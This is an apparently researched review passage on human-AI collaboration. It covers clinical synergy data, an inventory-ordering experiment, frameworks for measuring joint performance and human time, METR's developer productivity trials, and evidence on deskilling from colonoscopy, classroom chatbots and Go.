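| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The pattern matches the earlier experiments. Synergy appeared in none of the first four tasks, where the AI outperformed clinicians, but in all of the last three, where clinicians outperformed the AI. Wrong overrides outnumbered right ones in each of the first four tasks and in none of the last three.

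In the four tasks without synergy, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians were not deferring to the AI too readily. Only the AI was right in 2,016 cases, and clinicians rejected its answer in 1,339 of them (66%). Only the clinician was right in 1,188 cases, and clinicians gave up the correct answer in 169 of them (14%). Overall, only 43% of their overrides were right. These counts suggest a different cause from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which they suggest a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

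The order of the steps may have contributed, because people who have just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. Campagner and colleagues recommend asking for the person's judgement first, to keep people thinking for themselves. That should limit over-reliance on the AI, but it could worsen under-reliance where the AI is stronger than the person.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the AI was simulated in all four tasks without synergy, whereas two of the three tasks with synergy used real software. Clinicians may be able to recognise some of real software's errors, such as mistaking a normal variation for a fracture, but simulated errors may not be recognisable in this way. Both the AI's lead and the simulated advice could therefore have contributed to the lack of synergy.

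The gain was largest for the spinal X-rays, even though doctors sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI shared. They changed 16 shared answers from right to wrong and corrected 10 shared errors. The condition for synergy must therefore include these changes. The gain over the AI is the number of right overrides, minus wrong overrides, minus shared right answers that doctors made wrong, plus shared errors that they corrected. This gives 45 − 9 − 16 + 10, or 30 more correct answers than the AI gave in 288 decisions. The ten corrected cases are examples of what Hemmer and colleagues call the collaborative potential.

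### A gain in ordering stock

A more recent experiment, in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found synergy in a different kind of work. In it, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock of a product, earning money on each sale and paying to store what was left over. Each person played up to three games with different kinds of help. A conventional ordering algorithm suggested a quantity, and in some games a language model used that suggestion to make its own recommendation and explain it.

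| Who made the orders | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | 0.376 |
| The language model, using the algorithm | 0.482 |
| A person, using the algorithm | 0.466 |
| A person, using the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Averaged over the three games, people with the language model scored 10.2% more than the better of the person without the model and the model without the person. The "human alone" still had the algorithm's advice, so the experiment measures what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have the algorithm. That is a reasonable test for companies that already use such algorithms, but it doesn't measure how well people do with no help at all.

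People added value when they placed the orders themselves, but not when they could only guide the model occasionally.

People working with an AI can have a higher average score than either people alone or the AI alone, even if no individual beats the better of herself and the AI. Suppose one player scores 40 alone, another scores 80 and the AI scores 60. The weaker player copies the AI and gets 60, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 80. Their average with the AI is 70, compared with 60 for people alone and 60 for the AI alone.

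To check for this, Baek and colleagues compared the scores of people who used the language model with the scores other players would have had if each had taken the better of their own result and the AI's. By this stricter test, the average gain was clear in only one of the three games. In another, where the AI was strong, the model's users scored slightly lower on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

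Averages can also hide people who did benefit. Suppose that for 70% of players, the better of their own score and the AI's is at or below some level, but only 10% score that low when working with the AI. Then at least 60% must have beaten the better of the two scores when working with the AI, however the scores are matched to individuals. By this reasoning, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players did so, depending on the game. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 12% to 58% for the lowest, but they suggest that the gain did not come only from weak players copying the AI.

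People improved on the language model mainly by noticing changes in the situation. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model sometimes missed this and ordered too little, so players raised its orders. In another game, players ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

The game also showed players the demand after every order, so they got the outcome feedback that most earlier experiments lacked. This fits the argument by Berger and colleagues, but all players got this feedback, so the experiment can't show that it caused the gain.

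### What remains as AI improves

A more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake. Suppose a person is right in 70% of cases, her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and she never gives up a correct answer of her own. She may still reject the AI's answer in cases where only the AI is right. The last column shows the share of those answers she could reject before the team did worse than the AI alone.

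| AI alone | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Share she can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| 97% | 2.1% | 29.1% | 7% |

With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the team could gain at most 2.1 points, and the person would cancel that gain by wrongly rejecting about one in fourteen of those answers. In the four clinical tasks without synergy, clinicians rejected two in three.

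The same calculation suggests how hard it would be to improve on Microsoft's system. If the physicians' mistakes on the very hard cases were unrelated to the AI's, the physicians would be right and the AI wrong in about 6% of cases, and the reverse would be true in about 53%. To beat the AI, the physicians would have to correct its wrong answers more often than they replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Even if they corrected the AI in every case in the first group, they would have to accept more than 88% of its answers in the second. The fewer they corrected, the higher that share would have to be. The physicians' successes might instead be concentrated in the cases that the AI missed, which would make synergy easier, but overall scores can't show whether they were.

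Beating the better of the two would be even harder if the person and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use a mathematical model in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* to argue that once their errors are too strongly correlated, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. The formula for this correlation limit is exact only when both are little better than guessing, so it does not show where the limit lies for a highly accurate AI.

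The table assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same and that she cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Information that the AI lacks can change this. If a patient mentions a metal implant that the software has mistaken for a fracture, the doctor has a specific reason to override it, and she is far more likely to be right than in her average override. She could improve on even a very accurate AI by overriding it only in such cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that extra information helped radiologists on average, while AI predictions did not, which is a good reason to look for synergy where people have information the AI lacks.

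People's advantage is less secure when it comes only from reasoning better about information the AI also has. In the inventory game, the language model had delivery records showing that orders were going missing but did not detect the pattern. A better model probably would, and that part of the human contribution would disappear. People might then add more by giving the system information it lacks, such as a supplier's warning about a strike, than by checking its orders.

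Guo and colleagues' model also leaves out discussions in which a person and an AI work out an answer that neither had at the start. Most of the experiments gave people a finished recommendation to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence of how much such discussions could add. Current AI systems can ask a doctor what she has noticed, suggest another test and revise their own diagnosis in response. If these exchanges lead to correct answers in cases that each would have got wrong alone, a team could still improve on an AI that is better than the person on almost every case.

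## How to measure a joint system: comparisons, human time and skills

Scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together can show synergy, but they don't measure how much human time the work took or whether people keep their skills. The choice of test also affects which systems developers build, because they try to raise the scores they publish.

### Benchmarks steer what developers build

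Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that benchmarks direct research and that most of them test AI without people. A developer can raise a score on these benchmarks only by making the model better at doing the task alone, so the field gets better at replacing people than at helping them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together.

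According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the designers of a test for a joint system must specify who takes part, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. Changing what they can see and do can change the result even when the model stays the same. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite an experiment on creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model did most of the writing.

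Kulveit and colleagues also list abilities that ordinary benchmarks rarely reward, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the user's expertise and helping the user learn. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a model gains nothing by asking for more. But in the medical experiment described earlier, patients often left out important symptoms, and a chatbot that asked about them would have been more useful. Kulveit and colleagues also give an economic reason for testing teams, which is that technology that complements workers tends to raise their productivity and can raise their wages, while technology that replaces them can lower wages and increase inequality.

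Benchmarks plausibly steer development, but the argument rests on general reasoning and economic theory. Nobody has compared developers who aim at team scores with those who aim at model scores. Customers also influence what companies build, and many want tools that work well with their staff. Team tests do not automatically favour systems that need people, because a team can score very well when the AI does everything and the person clicks "submit". Only a comparison with the AI alone would reveal this.

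### Three tiers of testing

The main objections to testing teams are that it is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that paying engineers to complete 50 one-hour tasks with AI would cost around $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. It also suggests using two or three engineers per task for a better estimate. Testing is slow because researchers have to recruit participants and often need approval from an ethics board. Results are hard to reproduce because a second group of participants may be more skilled or try harder.

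Kulveit and colleagues accept these difficulties and do not want to abandon model scores. They propose three tiers:

1. Tests of the model alone, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic abilities.
2. Tests with substitutes for people, such as simulated users, to improve the design of the collaboration quickly.
3. Tests with real participants, for systems that are close to release or to establish how well teams do in a new field.

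Shared testing platforms would spread the cost of the third tier. Researchers can account for differences between participants by having each person work both with and without the AI, by recruiting enough people and by reporting their characteristics. Differences between users can also be part of the test, since a good assistant should adapt to them.

The second tier is the weakest, because simulated users often behave unlike real ones. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and would not let simulations replace the third tier. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models. A language model judged whether each assistant behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for users, such as guiding a student's reasoning (good) or doing the student's task without teaching anything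 (bad). The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge. These results can help a developer find harmful behaviour in a model, but they do not measure how much anyone learned, because no students took part.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using software problems from public projects for a first test with real participants. They would compare four conditions: the human alone, the AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. They would measure the quality of the code, the time taken, how often participants rightly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions, and how well participants solved other problems without AI before and after the test.

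### Counting human time

Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow a tool from economics to compare results that use different amounts of human time. A production function gives the output that a firm gets from its capital and labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes the version for a joint system as:

Y = f(K, L)

Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Each model has its own function f. The three conditions needed to judge a joint system are all values of this function:

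human alone = f(0, L)

AI alone = f(K, 0)

together = f(K, L)

The function also gives the value of extra human time, ∂f/∂L, which is how much performance rises per added minute if the computing budget stays the same.

Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. A radiologist working alone takes five minutes per scan and gets 70 right. She could also review some or all of the scans with the AI's help, starting with those the AI is least certain about. An hour of her time could instead prevent one mistake elsewhere in the hospital, so the last column subtracts 1/60 of a correct answer for each minute she spends on the scans.

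| Arrangement | Human minutes | Correct answers | Added minutes per added correct answer | Correct answers minus the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 500 | 70 | – | 61.7 |
| AI alone | 0 | 80 | – | 80.0 |
| Together on 20 scans, AI alone on the rest | 100 | 82 | 50 | 80.3 |
| Together on 40 scans, AI alone on the rest | 200 | 83 | 100 | 79.7 |
| Together on all 100 scans | 500 | 84 | 300 | 75.7 |

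Having the radiologist review every scan gives the highest score and achieves synergy, but it is a poor use of her time. It takes 500 minutes and adds four correct answers to the AI's 80, while the same time could have prevented about eight mistakes elsewhere. The best choice is to have her review only the 20 least certain scans. This takes 100 minutes and adds two correct answers, or one every 50 minutes, while preventing a mistake elsewhere takes 60. The next 100 minutes of review would add only one. A hospital that would spend more than five hours to prevent one mistake should still have her review every scan.

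The AI alone should also be tested on the same budget as the joint system. The money that pays for 100 minutes of a radiologist's time might instead pay for running the AI several times on each scan and combining its answers. If that raised the AI's score to 83, paying the radiologist to review 20 scans would no longer be the better use of the money.

L should include the time of everyone whose work changes, which may be hard to count. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing code, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A test that timed only the programmer would have missed this work.

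### Why synergy is not enough

Synergy is a yes-or-no property, so it ignores the size and cost of a gain. To take account of both, Ferrario and colleagues suggest subtracting the cost of working together from the gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

Δ is the reduction in errors compared with the better of the human and the AI working alone, c is the extra time that working together takes, and λ converts that time into errors. In the radiology example, λ is 1/60 of an error per minute. Institutions may reasonably choose different values, so a claim that joint work is worthwhile means little without the value of λ.

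They illustrate the problem with a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recordings. Its examiner and its software are both very accurate and usually agree. Working through a case together makes them slightly more accurate, but the examiner has to document every extra step well enough to defend it in court, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory would do better to set clear limits on when to use the software and to check its examiners' competence regularly.

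Synergy is also impossible if the AI never makes a mistake, even though a person who followed such an AI would get excellent results. A joint system that shows synergy on average can still do worse for some group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, and they advise regulators not to require synergy.

### The best result anyone could have reached

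A low joint score may mean that people used the AI badly, or that there was little to gain from working with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by working out what a perfectly rational decision-maker would have scored with the same information. This decision-maker sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the answer more likely to be correct. The resulting score, called the rational benchmark, is the upper end of the scale. The lower end is the rational baseline, the score from always following either the human or the AI, whichever is better overall.

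In the earlier example of 100 scans, the person and the AI were both right on 58, only the person was right on 12, only the AI was right on 22, and neither was right on 8. Suppose that 14 of their 34 disagreements concerned blurred scans, and the person was right on 10 of these. The other 20 concerned sharp scans, and the AI was right on 18. Always following the AI gives 80 correct answers. A rational decision-maker would follow the person on blurred scans and the AI on sharp ones, which gives 58 + 10 + 18 = 86. This information can therefore add at most 6 correct answers.

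The framework also separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To tell them apart, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does. The table applies this to the two people from the earlier example.

| | First person | Second person |
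|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the AI | 20 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| Her score with the AI | 84 | 76 |
| Best average score at that rate | 86 | 84.4 |
| Reliance loss, in correct answers | 0 | 1.6 |
| Discrimination loss, in correct answers | 2 | 8.4 |

The second person follows the AI slightly too rarely, but that explains little of her low score. She could recover at most 1.6 correct answers by trusting it more, but could recover 8.4 by learning to use it on sharp scans and not on blurred ones.

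Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test. People using the AI achieved synergy, but only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from accepting its advice in the wrong cases. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers, so a failure to find synergy there is almost no evidence of how well people use advice.

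The benchmark allows only a choice between the two answers, so it leaves out any better answer that a person and an AI could work out together. It can also be too high when every case is different, because the calculation then treats each known outcome as if someone could have foreseen it. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions by grouping similar cases.

A related measure can help a team decide whether to run a trial. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates how much better decisions could become if one side also made the best use of the other's information. If adding doctors' decisions to an AI's predictions could improve the result by only half a percentage point, a hospital has little reason to spend a year looking for the best way to combine them.

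### Ability alone and ability with AI

A joint score also depends on who the people are. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to reasoning problems, with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

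This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. For example, two people could each have a 50% chance alone, while one has a 60% chance with the AI and the other 80%.

One ability score per person would be enough if the same skill determined how well people did alone and with the AI. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a statistical model with two abilities per person predicted people's answers better than a model with one. The difference was about five standard errors, which chance variation could not easily explain. People who were good at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI but not alone. That makes sense,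 because a user has to work out what the AI has not understood. But this is only a correlation, so it does not show that training people in this skill would improve their results.

Riedl and Weidmann report that access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b raised it by 23. They call this synergy, but in the terms used here it is augmentation, because the gain is measured against the human alone. The strongest participants still performed best with AI, but the weakest gained the most.

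The finding means that a trial's result may not hold elsewhere. Two hospitals could employ equally accurate radiologists and still get different results from the same software, because one group is better at working with it. Researchers should therefore measure both how accurate participants are on their own and how well they work with AI, or at least report their participants' experience with AI.

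### How to run a sound trial

Many of these measures are meaningful only if the underlying trial is sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules from medicine, psychology and economics to trials that randomly assign access to AI.

Researchers first have to choose an outcome that reflects what they care about. If they count lines of code, for example, AI may raise the number just by writing longer programs. They then have to decide whether to randomise people or groups. If colleagues share their work, a programmer without AI may receive code that a colleague's AI wrote, so it is better to randomise whole teams.

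The comparison must also stay the same throughout the trial. If a company updated its model halfway through, early and late participants would be using different tools, so researchers should fix the version in advance. They should also check that the control group is not secretly using AI, which would make the measured effect too small.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish their plan, including the subgroups they intend to compare. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005. This means that if AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur in fewer than one in 200 trials, compared with the usual threshold of one in 20. The stricter rule reduces false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

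The guidelines also recommend stating each result with the people, task, type of AI access, comparison and period it applies to. A result from beginners using one chatbot for an hour should not become a claim about "AI" and "workers". Other researchers should be able to check the data and analysis. These rules draw on long experience in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves AI trials.

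Even a trial that follows all of them can measure only augmentation, unless the researchers also run the AI alone on the same tasks.

### What developers believed and what happened

A survey is much cheaper than a trial, but people can be wrong about how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were already fixed, nobody could make AI look more productive by splitting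 a task into several smaller ones.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The table combines the results of both experiments.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
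| Measured from August 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first experiment, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take 46 minutes and afterwards believed it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting time reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

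The researchers also relied on developers to report how long they had worked on each task, with screen recordings as a check. But a developer can note when she starts and finishes, whereas she can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. In a survey she has to guess that time, while randomisation provides an actual comparison.

The slowdown is less certain than the gap between belief and measurement. The confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would not meet the guidelines' threshold of 0.005. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a real slowdown at 66% to 79%, after allowing for how much results usually vary between trials. Becker and colleagues warn that their result applies to experts working on large projects they know well, and that later models might speed up the same people.

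The second experiment suggests that this may have happened, but it had a new problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one, but considers the data only weak evidence of its size.

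Surveys do not solve this problem. When METR asked 349 technical workers in 2026 how AI had changed the value of their work, typical answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR gave reasons to doubt such large figures. People also take on different tasks when they have AI, so the time saved on their old tasks, the time saved on their new ones and the total value of their work can differ substantially.

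METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses another design. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a model-training program, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. In the production function, the newer model gave the same Y for a little over half of L. Because everyone had a capable AI, participants had less reason to refuse. But this was a small pilot on one task, and it had no group working unaided, so it measures how much better one AI is than the other, not how much either helps.

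### When skills change

Months of working with AI can change people's skills, and a trial that lasts an afternoon cannot measure that change. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

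That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It suggests that doctors who got used to the AI's prompts searched less well without them. However, the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Schools provide stronger evidence because researchers can assign classes at random. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

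| Compared with students who had no AI | Score in practice | Score in the later exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

If the researchers had stopped after the practice session, the ordinary chatbot would have looked like a clear success. Students could get answers from it without learning how to find them. The hints largely prevented this harm, but students who received them did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

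Professional Go players appear to have improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after AI programs surpassed the best players. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves became better.

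The players made these moves without AI, so the improvement was in their own skill. The study cannot prove that AI caused it, because it has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Some of the improvement may also have come from memorising sequences that the programs often play. But the timing is consistent with AI being the cause, and players had an obvious way to learn, by studying a program's moves after a game and trying them in the next one.

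The results may differ because people used the AI differently. Go players studied with AI and then had to play without it, which gave them a reason to understand its moves. The doctors had help while they were searching, and the students with the ordinary chatbot could let it do the exercise. These studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test. Similar people would use the same AI, with one group getting help during the task and the other using it to study afterwards.

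Skill loss can make a joint system look better. Suppose doctors find 70% of tumours alone and 84% with AI, a gain of 14 percentage points. After a year, they still find 84% with AI but only 60% alone. The measured gain has grown to 24 points, although patients are no better off and doctors would miss more tumours than before if the software failed. Comparing each new result with the doctors' original 70%, or with a control group that kept working without AI, would avoid this mistake.

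The before-and-after test of unaided skill that Kulveit and colleagues propose would detect such changes if researchers repeated it over months instead of giving it only at the end of one session. Researchers should use new cases each time so that people can't rely on remembered answers. A hospital could have its doctors perform a small, randomly chosen share of examinations without AI, provided that patients don't lose a real benefit. If patients would lose one, the hospital could more safely test doctors on stored images with known outcomes, although this wouldn't measure how well a doctor moves the camera during a live examination.
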